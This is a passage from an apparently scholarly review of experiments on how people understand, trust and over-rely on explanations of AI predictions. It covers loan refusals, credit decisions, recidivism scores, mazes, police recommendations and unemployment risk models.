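Studies of formats often change both the information in the explanation and the way it looks at the same time. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the two, using QCancer, a tool that predicts a person's risk of cancer. Members of the public and medical students judged three kinds of explanation: a chart of SHAP weights, a chart of Occlusion-1 results, and a text version of Occlusion-1 results. Occlusion-1 is simpler than SHAP and removes one factor at a time, like the leave-one-out method described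 earlier.

Participants rated Occlusion-1, the simpler method, higher than SHAP for comprehension and trust. But when the researchers compared its text and chart versions separately, only the text version clearly outscored the SHAP chart, so people may mostly have been responding to the text. A text version of SHAP would have been the best way to check this, but the experiments didn't include one. Participants also rated their own comprehension, so the text may have felt clearer without being better understood.

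Tested comprehension seems to depend more on an explanation's content than on its presentation. In the experiment with simulated loan applicants described earlier, people answered far more questions correctly when a counterfactual gave ranges instead of single values, while the choice of table, sentences or number lines made no significant difference. In 2025, Julien Delaunay and colleagues presented feature weights, rules and counterfactuals as graphics or text, and similarly found that the type of explanation affected comprehension, while the graphics affected people's confidence.

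### Weights, rules, counterfactuals and examples

Findings vary on which type of explanation people understand best. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) asked people to judge loan applications with the help of an AI system and different types of explanation. Participants who saw feature weights and those who saw counterfactuals differed significantly in how well they understood the explanations. In written comments, 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, 11 said examples were an easy and fast way to compare applications, and 8 found feature weights helpful. One participant found the explanation very helpful but hard to trust without knowing how the AI worked.

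Such comments are a poor guide to comprehension. In 2020, Jeyakumar and colleagues found that people mostly preferred examples to other explanations of neural networks. But *Features of Explainability* (2022) cites an experiment with contrastive explanations, which compare the system's decision with an alternative, where rules worked better than examples. The rules helped people identify the feature that had decided the outcome and made them feel that they understood the system better.

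The loan case suggests why people might like explanations by example and still learn less from them. Past applicants who resemble the refused applicant are easy to picture, and their refusals seem to explain hers, but they don't show which two changes would get her the loan. The letter with the rules is drier, but it gives her that answer.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 adults in the UK, of whom 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about models that used seven measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict a high or low risk of a disease. The researchers chose simple models, a decision tree and a logistic regression, to be sure that every explanation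 was correct and that any false conclusion came from how participants read it.

Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Each explanation contained enough information to settle only one of its two statements.

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | How important these two measurements are |
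| Bar chart of each measurement's overall importance | 68% | Whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk |
| Counterfactual, in a sentence | 53% | How important the two measurements it mentions are |
| The model itself, as a tree or a formula | 50% | The combined effect of several measurements |

Guessing "true" or "false" at random would score 50% on the statements that the explanation gave enough information to answer, so the counterfactual and the model itself helped very little. Non-experts may be unable to use even a simple model that they can see in full.

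People were much worse at recognizing what the explanations did not show. Only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer" for the counterfactual, and even fewer did for the other three explanations. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. Many who saw the map concluded that its two measurements were the most important of the seven, but the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. People who saw the bar chart inferred that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, although the bars showed only how much the model relied on BMI.

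People who understood more of the stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew unsupported conclusions were also significantly more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell. A person's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether they have understood an explanation.

The more secure result from Xuan and colleagues is that most people read too much into all four explanations. They also conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more misleading, but their results only partly support this. Participants recognised the limits of the counterfactual significantly more often than those of the other three explanations. But they did not do significantly worse with the two easy charts than with the model itself, which was the hardest to understand. Each explanation also had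 its own statements, and some may have been more tempting than others.

The refused applicant could make the same mistake with her counterfactual, which doesn't show whether her income or her debt-collection account lowered her score more. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly, as the explanation cards described earlier are meant to do, but their experiment did not test whether readers heed such warnings.

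### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Explanations of complex models are usually only partly faithful, and researchers work hard to make them slightly more so. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether such gains improve understanding. They asked 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to predict how an AI system would classify wavy curves as A or B. The researchers generated the curves and classifications themselves instead of using a real AI model, so they knew the correct explanation for each classification.

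Each curve had 200 points, and a hidden peak or valley 30 points wide determined its class. Random ups and downs of similar size made this feature hard to spot, and participants had no everyday knowledge that could help. A heatmap marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. In the fully correct version, it covered the whole peak or valley. For the other versions, the researchers shifted it sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature.

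Participants first practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction. They then predicted 20 more without feedback and described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
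| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. At 85% correctness, average accuracy was 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. This comparison therefore doesn't show whether 85% correctness is good enough or the last 15% matters.

Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding collapses somewhere between 100% and 70% heatmap correctness and then stays level, because participants' accuracy barely fell between 70% and 55%. But participants were already close to guessing at 70%, so a steady decline that stops at the level of guesswork would produce much the same results. Every participant also saw some heatmap, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the poor ones were useless or misled people.

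Fully correct heatmaps did not work for everyone either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the rest stayed near 50%. The heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys decided the class. Across the whole study, 23 people described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath.

Only 12 of the 23 people who predicted successfully named the right pattern. Some of the others may have learned to recognise it but not to explain it, since an abstract curve is hard to describe.

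People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether an explanation was wrong. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although each of these two groups' predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, and in most cases almost no correlation when they were not.

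These percentages can't be converted into other measures of faithfulness. Here, "70% correct" means that a highlight overlaps the right region by 70%, whereas a comprehensiveness of 0.7 describes a change in a model's output. So a seller could not use this experiment to argue that a particular faithfulness score is high enough.

### When understanding lowers trust

Companies often hope that an explanation will increase trust in their system. Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when the system is unfair. Their model based its loan recommendations on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and in a test it approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. Across all their experiments they surveyed 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

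In the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six displays for the same seven loan scenarios. LIME's bar chart and the ELI5 program's table list each feature's contribution. SHAP's waterfall plot stacks the contributions until they reach the prediction, and its force plot shows them in a single bar. Ceteris-paribus profiles draw a separate graph for each feature, showing how the prediction would change if only that feature changed. Anchors gives an if-then rule with some examples. The researchers used the same feature contributions and order throughout, taken from SHAP by default, so they compared the displays and not LIME's calculations with SHAP's.

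For each scenario, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards yes or no. They also answered questions about fairness and trust. The table gives average total scores.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
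| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People scored much higher on comprehension with the four displays that listed contributions than with the two that left people to infer them. This was partly because two of the three questions were about contributions. A question about whether five more working hours a week would change the decision might have favoured the ceteris-paribus profiles. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that those profiles were not mainly meant to show how important a feature is.

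Differences among the more successful displays were smaller. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that waterfall and force plots contain more information than a bar chart, such as how the contributions add up, but may be more complex. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, few people found the starting value of these sums useful, and some found SHAP's colours confusing because red meant a positive contribution.

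People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias seems to explain this. Participants with higher comprehension scores saw more bias, and those who saw more bias trusted the model less. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust after controlling for perceived bias.

Three further experiments tested this by changing one thing at a time. Their effect sizes are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

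- Adding explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the model with a fairer one, with a display designed to be easy to understand, lowered perceived bias by 0.33 and raised trust by 0.44.
- Keeping the unfair model but making its display more complicated, with extra graphs that appeared under the mouse pointer, lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20. Comprehension hardly changed.

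Understanding lowered trust in a model that people had good reason to distrust, and trust partly recovered when the model was fairer, so understanding does not lower trust in general. The third experiment is more worrying, because a company could make an unfair system seem fairer by cluttering the display, without changing the model or publishing any wrong numbers.

People can also perceive bias without correctly detecting it. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory just because they saw sex and age among its features. Self-interest had a larger effect than any of the display changes. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when people thought the model would give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them.

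### Adding text from a language model

A language model could explain charts to people who struggle with them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people and seven displays, including a LIME chart, two SHAP plots and a heatmap of a circuit board. Everyone saw each display twice, once without an explanation and once with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers reversed the order in half of the design so that practice would not favour either version.

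Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the text was present, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Self-rated understanding increased for all seven displays, by 0.19 for the one people already found clearest and by 0.53 for the circuit board. An earlier version of the experiment, with 63 people and text from GPT-4o, found similar gains.

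The study measured only "perceived" understanding, the term used in its title, and never tested whether people had understood the displays correctly. The experiments with imperfect heatmaps show that perceived understanding can be far from actual performance. Truss and colleagues found that nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in self-rated understanding. But the same people rated both at the same time, so a good overall impression of the text could have raised both ratings.

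The text also included reasons for trust that were not in the display. For the circuit board, it included an earlier study's finding that such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The researchers had instructed the language model to include any such improvements in accuracy. This finding may be relevant to an inspector, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the board was rejected.

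The sample is another reason for caution. Of the 128 participants, 59% said they used explainable-AI tools at least once a week, so either they were unusually experienced or many misunderstood the question. Only 75 passed all the attention checks, although their results were much the same as the full sample's.

A clearer explanation raised trust in this experiment but lowered it in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. The results seem to conflict, but Truss and colleagues did not compare good models with bad ones. To test whether their texts produce justified trust, they would have to include a model with a serious fault and see whether trust falls when the text describes the fault.

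### Effects that recur and effects that depend on the task

The most consistent result is that people answer more questions correctly when the explanation explicitly states the information they need. Ranges helped with counterfactuals in this way, and printed contributions helped with the ceteris-paribus profiles. Wording and graphics have a less certain effect on what people can work out but often change how confident or trusting people feel. Self-ratings were an unreliable substitute for a test wherever researchers compared the two.

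No type of explanation did best on all of these tasks. Rules beat examples when people had to identify the decisive feature, but Anchors' rules came last when the questions were about each feature's contribution. In Xuan and colleagues' study, counterfactuals conveyed their content poorly but misled fewer participants about what the explanations left out. These rankings depend on the questions as well as the formats, so a lender can't simply adopt the format that did best in someone else's experiment.

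The refused applicant most needs to know what would get her the loan. A bar chart of her SHAP weights might show her which factor counted most and still leave her wrongly expecting a loan once her debt record is clear. Before choosing a format, the lender could test draft letters on a few dozen people by asking whether she would get the loan if only the debt-collection account were gone. If many wrongly said yes, the letter would need rewriting, even if they said it was clear.

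## Do explanations help people notice a wrong decision?

A person can understand how a model reached a decision and still not notice that the decision is wrong. Researchers call accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. Both matter, because someone who rejects every decision will catch every error but also reject every correct decision.

The lender's decision to refuse the applicant could be wrong in two ways. The debt-collection account on her file might belong to somebody else, in which case the lender applied its formula to false data. Or the formula itself might be a poor guide to who repays. She can check her own records to see whether the account is hers, but to notice the second error she would have to judge the formula.

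### Five credit decisions and four explanations

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error on 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined being the applicant in five invented cases, took each applicant's profile as true, and accepted or challenged each decision. The researchers warned them that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers. The algorithm was a small decision tree, built from real credit files, that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months.

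One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- **Reliance on one feature.** The algorithm considered only debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- **A relevant feature ignored.** The algorithm left out, among other things, an income of £280,000.

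Each participant saw one of four explanations, assigned at random. The "data" version listed all the information available to the algorithm, used or not, with the sources and the averages for past applicants. The "features" version listed only the information the algorithm used, and showed how important each item was and whether it helped or hurt the application. A combined version added the sources and averages to that list, and a fourth version also gave the exact decision rule.

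The table gives the percentage of correct judgements with the data version and the difference, in percentage points, with each of the others.

| | Data | Features | Combined | Combined + rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
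| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| *Confident they could challenge a wrong decision* | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Nearly everyone in all four groups accepted the correct decisions, so the data group did not do better simply by challenging everything. The groups differed on the wrong decisions. The features and combined versions helped slightly more people catch the false debt-collection account, but all three versions that showed how the algorithm weighed features made people less likely to challenge its flawed logic. When the explanation included the rule, only about three in ten people challenged the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income.

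People in those three groups were better than the data group at identifying which feature mattered most, but worse at identifying how the lender used the algorithm. On the first question, 67% of the data group answered correctly, and the three groups did 16 to 18 percentage points better. On the second, only 46% of the data group answered correctly, and the three groups did 1 to 12 points worse. The three groups were still more likely than the data group to say that they had enough information and could challenge a wrong decision, although their judgements were worse on average.

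The overall scores depend on the researchers' choice of cases. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and two of those three involved flawed logic. If a lender's errors were mostly false data, the features version might score slightly higher than the others. Participants could check only one error, the false account, because the researchers labelled the other refusals wrong by comparing them with their own predictions of who would miss a payment. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. All four were tables in the same style, so the experiment compares the content of explanations but doesn't compare text with pictures.

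### Why more information can hide an error

Belton and colleagues propose two speculative reasons for their results. The first is that the feature lists were shorter than the list of all available data, so a false entry may have been easier to spot. They warn that this advantage could reverse for an algorithm that uses more features. But list length can't explain the results for flawed logic, where the group with the most entries to read did best.

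They also suggest that showing people the algorithm's logic leads them to check whether the algorithm followed its own rule, rather than judge whether the applicant should get credit. The algorithm did follow its rule in both flawed-logic cases. The best evidence for this suggestion comes from comparing the third and fourth explanations, which differed only in that the fourth stated the rule. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who challenged the decision by 12 percentage points when the algorithm relied on one feature and by 5 points when it ignored a relevant feature.

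The data version may also have helped simply by putting the applicant's details beside the averages for past applicants, where an income of £280,000 would have stood out. The experiment can't separate this effect from the second suggestion.

Either way, the results complicate the case for a refusal letter that lists every rule. A refused applicant can learn from such a letter what she would need to get the loan. But an applicant with a very high income and one small debt in collection can confirm from it that he broke a rule, and still have no reason to ask whether that rule makes sense for someone like him.

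Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of too much information more directly in an earlier set of experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a pricing model. Some saw the model's formula, with two features or eight, and others saw only its predictions. The model was interpretable by design, so the explanation was certain to be faithful.

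People who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. They were no more likely to follow its predictions than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, although for ordinary apartments people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

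In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, a message warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less, but there was no significant difference among those who were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment's unusual features.

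They also considered whether the effect came from having people guess the model's price before giving their own, as the first two experiments did. Those who knew the formula would have guessed the inflated price more accurately, and that guess may have pulled their own estimate upwards. But the effect was still there in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

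The researchers had themselves used the visible formula to work out which apartment would expose its weakness. Transparency may therefore help someone looking for a model's faults more than someone working through one case after another.

### Predicting who will reoffend

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 559 people in the US each read the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial. The experiment tested SHAP and counterfactual explanations, and one group saw the model's score without an explanation.

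A control group saw only the profiles. The other five groups also saw a model's risk score, and four of them got an explanation too. The SHAP explanations listed either all the features in order of importance or only the strongest one in each direction. The counterfactual explanations gave three changes to the profile that would have moved the defendant from high risk to low or medium risk, or the reverse. In one version the changes could involve any of the model's six features, and in the other only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

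A perfect accuracy score is 1, and the model alone scored 0.80. The last column shows how far each group closed the gap between the control group and the model.

| Shown with the profile | Accuracy score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Risk score and all SHAP features | 0.76 | 54% |
| Risk score and strongest SHAP features | 0.75 | 47% |
| Risk score and counterfactuals, any feature | 0.75 | 45% |
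| Risk score and counterfactuals, three features | 0.74 | 38% |

Every group that saw an explanation did better than the control group, but no explanation improved significantly on the risk score alone. In every group, people's confidence in their own ratings was unrelated to their accuracy.

The results differed slightly when the model was wrong, meaning it had rated someone high-risk who did not reoffend or low-risk who did. In these cases, only the counterfactuals that could change any feature helped significantly, possibly because a counterfactual can expose absurd logic. One participant noticed that the algorithm would have given a defendant a *lower* score if he had faced more juvenile charges. But this group's overall accuracy was no better than with the score alone, so the counterfactuals may have made people more accurate when the score was wrong and less accurate when it was right.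 This was also just one significant result among four explanations, so it needs to be replicated.

Some of the corrections probably had little to do with the explanations. In every group, people lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones, and some wrote that they expected algorithms to be racially biased. This racial difference was smallest among people who saw only the score (0.15 points) and largest among those who saw the freer counterfactuals (0.59 points).

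A wrong risk score is also much harder to recognise than a false entry in a credit file. People cannot tell from a defendant's profile whether that person went on to reoffend, so even a perfectly faithful explanation may have done little to help them spot a wrong score.

### An explanation as a sign of competence

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Some used SHAP, and others used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which is interpretable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

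The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed. One of the others wasn't sure why 38 should matter but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it". The exercise covered six common problems, and participants identified 2.5 on average. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

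Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For each kind of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately describe the scores it showed. The researchers showed about half of them charts with the feature names switched, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These charts lowered people's confidence in the model but did not make them significantly less willing to put it into use. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model fairly ready for use, though those with more machine-learning experience were more cautious.

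Some of the trust came from the tools' reputation. One data scientist admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. The charts were supposed to help people question the model, but several participants used them to explain away anything suspicious.

Members of the public may also respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two representative survey experiments with a mock version of a system used by the Dutch police. The first, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, of the reasons for a recommendation, and of both. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the result the person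 wanted. The researchers conclude that explanations of any form increase trust, and suggest that people may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain itself.

That could be good for a public service whose recommendations are sound. But the Dutch experiments measured trust, not whether people noticed mistakes, and trust that rises with any explanation doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. Explanations also don't always raise trust. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, people who better understood an unfair loan model tended to trust it less.

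### When explanations did reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend. Explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments, and the researchers suspect this was because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, someone answering a question about a passage would have to read the written explanation as well as the passage.

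Five experiments with 731 people tested this idea using mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a coloured line, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the line made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the line accepted wrong exits less often. Following the line until it crosses a wall is quicker than solving a maze of that size alone.

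In later experiments, the line drawn through the maze reduced over-reliance more than written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more effort to check because people had to trace the route themselves. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

If an AI's route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the route proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. A chart of SHAP weights for a loan decision offers no such proof, because even when the chart is faithful, the reader still has to decide whether the factors that moved the score should have moved it.

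Readers can check each step of written reasoning, much as they can check a path through a maze. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 204 people to answer 15 reasoning questions, read a language model's argument for one of the answers to each, and then revise their own answer if they wished. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer. Half of the conditions presented the arguments as text, and the other half presented the same content as graphs linking premises to conclusions.

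On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people who saw the graph accepted 20 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. But on puzzles about visual patterns, they rejected 19 points more of the correct answers and corrected 23 points fewer of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that a graph matches the steps of a logic puzzle, whereas people have to check a claim about a visual pattern against the picture. On both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less.

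This experiment compared two explanation formats but did not compare either with giving no explanation. The researchers also supplied the answers that the language model argued for, so the results show how well people spot a bad argument, not how faithful explanations are.

Making people think harder can also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study of "cognitive forcing", which includes measures such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong predictions but also fewer correct ones, and they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The graphs had a similar effect on people who enjoy demanding thinking. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell more, but the number of correct answers they rejected also rose more.

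A loan applicant can spot a false entry in her credit file by comparing it with what she knows about herself. This takes little time, and she has good reason to do it. At least 92% of the FCA's participants caught this kind of error, whichever explanation they saw. A badly designed rule is much harder for an applicant to recognise. To judge whether a debt-collection account should outweigh an income of £280,000, she would need to know whether other borrowers with both had repaid their loans, and an explanation of her own refusal doesn't include that.

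## What do policy makers and other officials understand?

No published experiment appears to have compared explanation formats on legislators, ministers' advisers or senior officials. Researchers have tested police officers, employment counsellors and hiring managers, but these people deal with individuals rather than with policy, so the results are indirect evidence about policy makers. How far the results apply depends on what a policy maker would need an explanation for.

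### Writing the rules, approving a system and using it

Legislators and their advisers write rules for classes of systems. Agency heads and regulators decide whether a particular system may be used. Social workers, police officers and counsellors then act on its outputs in individual cases.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, identified five uses of explanations from their experience of over a hundred projects. These are finding faults in a model, deciding whether to adopt it, deciding whether to act on a prediction, choosing what action to take, and helping the affected person get a better outcome. Their main example is a model that lists the police officers most likely to be involved in an incident such as unjustified use of force in the next 12 months. The length of the list depends on how many officers the department has the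 capacity to help. Applied to this example, the three official roles look like this:

| Role | Question | Explanation that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | Should police departments be allowed to use such models, and on what conditions? | None of the five uses covers this |
| Approves the system | Does this model rely on sensible factors, and does it work well enough? | A global summary of what raises or lowers the risk score |
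| Acts on its outputs | Is the warning about this officer credible, and what would help him? | The factors behind his score, with similar cases for comparison |

Amarasinghe and colleagues mention policy makers as people who must trust a model before they adopt it. That describes an official who approves a particular system, but a legislator may be drafting a law for hundreds of systems, many of them not yet built. An explanation of any one system gives her only an example of what the law would cover.

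The person who approves the police model needs an explanation in terms a senior police officer would recognise. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' example, such an officer can interpret "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data".

A readable list of factors can also reveal a fault that test results don't show. Police departments often take a long time to decide whether an incident was unjustified. If the training records include that later verdict, the model can learn from information it won't have when it makes real predictions. It will then do very well in tests and worse in use. Someone who knows the records could spot the problem if the status of the case appears among the most important factors.

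Suppose an explanation shows that an officer's recent assignments raised his risk score, and his records show that he had repeatedly attended high-stress incidents. The explanation might suggest giving him calmer duties for a while, but it can't show that this would work, because the factors that predict an incident don't necessarily cause it.

In 2020, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no well-designed user study that established the value of any explanation method for any of the five uses they considered. For trust and adoption, every type of method got the lowest of their three ratings. They wanted experiments that use a real policy problem, real data and the people who do the job, and that include control groups to measure what the explanation adds.

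### When an explanation contradicts what officials believe

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) came close to that standard with a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there judge whether each newly registered person is likely to stay unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, a model gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or replace.

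The researchers randomised six job centres. At three of them, 77 counsellors saw only the score and the rating. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw a SHAP explanation with six features. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

The model tended to rate college graduates as a higher risk, but counsellors who saw no explanations often lowered those ratings. Wan and colleagues inferred that counsellors as a group expected a degree to help people find work.

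A further analysis covered the 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. When college education was not among the six features, counsellors with explanations judged correctly 3.5 percentage points less often than those without. The gap was 10.4 points wider when college education was included. Most of this increase came from cases in which counsellors replaced the model's rating with their own.

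Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to the feature that counsellors disagreed with and away from others that mattered. The experiment shows where accuracy fell but doesn't test whether this is why. It covered only six job centres, so differences between them could also explain part of the result. The Covid-19 pandemic began during the experiment and may have changed who found work. In another period or place, counsellors might have information that the model lacks, and their disagreement could then improve decisions.

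Still, these were real officials doing their jobs, and a standard explanation seems to have made their assessments less accurate. A minister who believes that degrees protect people from unemployment could react the same way to a chart that contradicts her, although nobody has tested this. The counsellors never learned whether their ratings had turned out to be right, so they had little chance to find out that their view of graduates was misleading them. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors where they and the model each went wrong, which may be a better remedy than changing the chart.

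Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used a similar model, called OTT, since 2020. It predicts whether a person will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors behind the prediction. Some staff use it to allocate case managers' time, and case managers use it to choose measures such as language training. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop to design better explanations for OTT with five consultants who work with it. Their prototypes offered detailed feedback and suggestions for helping clients. This is useful evidence of what such officials want, but a design workshop with five people can't show whether the new explanations would improve their decisions.

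### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested the effect of officials' prior judgement more directly. In an online survey, 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario they had to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which location most police would choose. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

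The system recommended either the expected location or the other one, with or without a one-sentence explanation. In the robbery scenario, one explanation was that suspects often flee by motorway. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. Some didn't complete all three scenarios, so the results cover 294 responses.

| Average trust in the advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
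| Advice matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was about 0.4 points higher when the advice matched police judgement, a statistically significant difference. The explanation raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a decrease of 0.13 points to an increase of 0.40, so a small increase remains possible.

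Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already think. The evidence that they follow such advice is weaker than the evidence that they trust it. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to choose its location, but this result was only just significant, and it does not directly link their choices to whether the advice matched their judgement. Officers rated advice that went against their judgement only somewhat lower than other advice, and still above the middle of the scale, so they did not reject it.

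Neither location was objectively right, so the experiment can't show whether the officers' trust was justified. The scripted explanations also gave reasons that police already knew, so explanations with new information might have changed more minds.

Police officers usually have to act quickly, whereas a policy maker may have weeks and a staff of advisers. But both already have opinions when they receive a system's advice. Selten and colleagues point out that these opinions can help or harm. An experienced officer may overrule bad advice, but he probably won't correct a system that has the same bias he does, and a fair system may not change his mind.

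### Asylum cases with rules or machine learning

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment from Delft University of Technology on whether people notice wrong advice when making government decisions. The cases were based on Dutch asylum requests and residence permit applications. Participants decided them without an algorithm, with business rules, or with machine learning. Business rules are explicit instructions that experts derive from the law, so a person can trace why the software recommends a refusal. The machine-learning system gave only a recommendation and a level of certainty. Both systems sometimes gave wrong recommendations.

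Janssen and colleagues found that people made more correct decisions with an algorithm than without one. Their findings also suggest that explainable systems, combined with experience, helped people detect wrong recommendations. But even experienced participants missed some mistakes, and the researchers conclude that being able to understand and trace a decision isn't enough to prevent errors.

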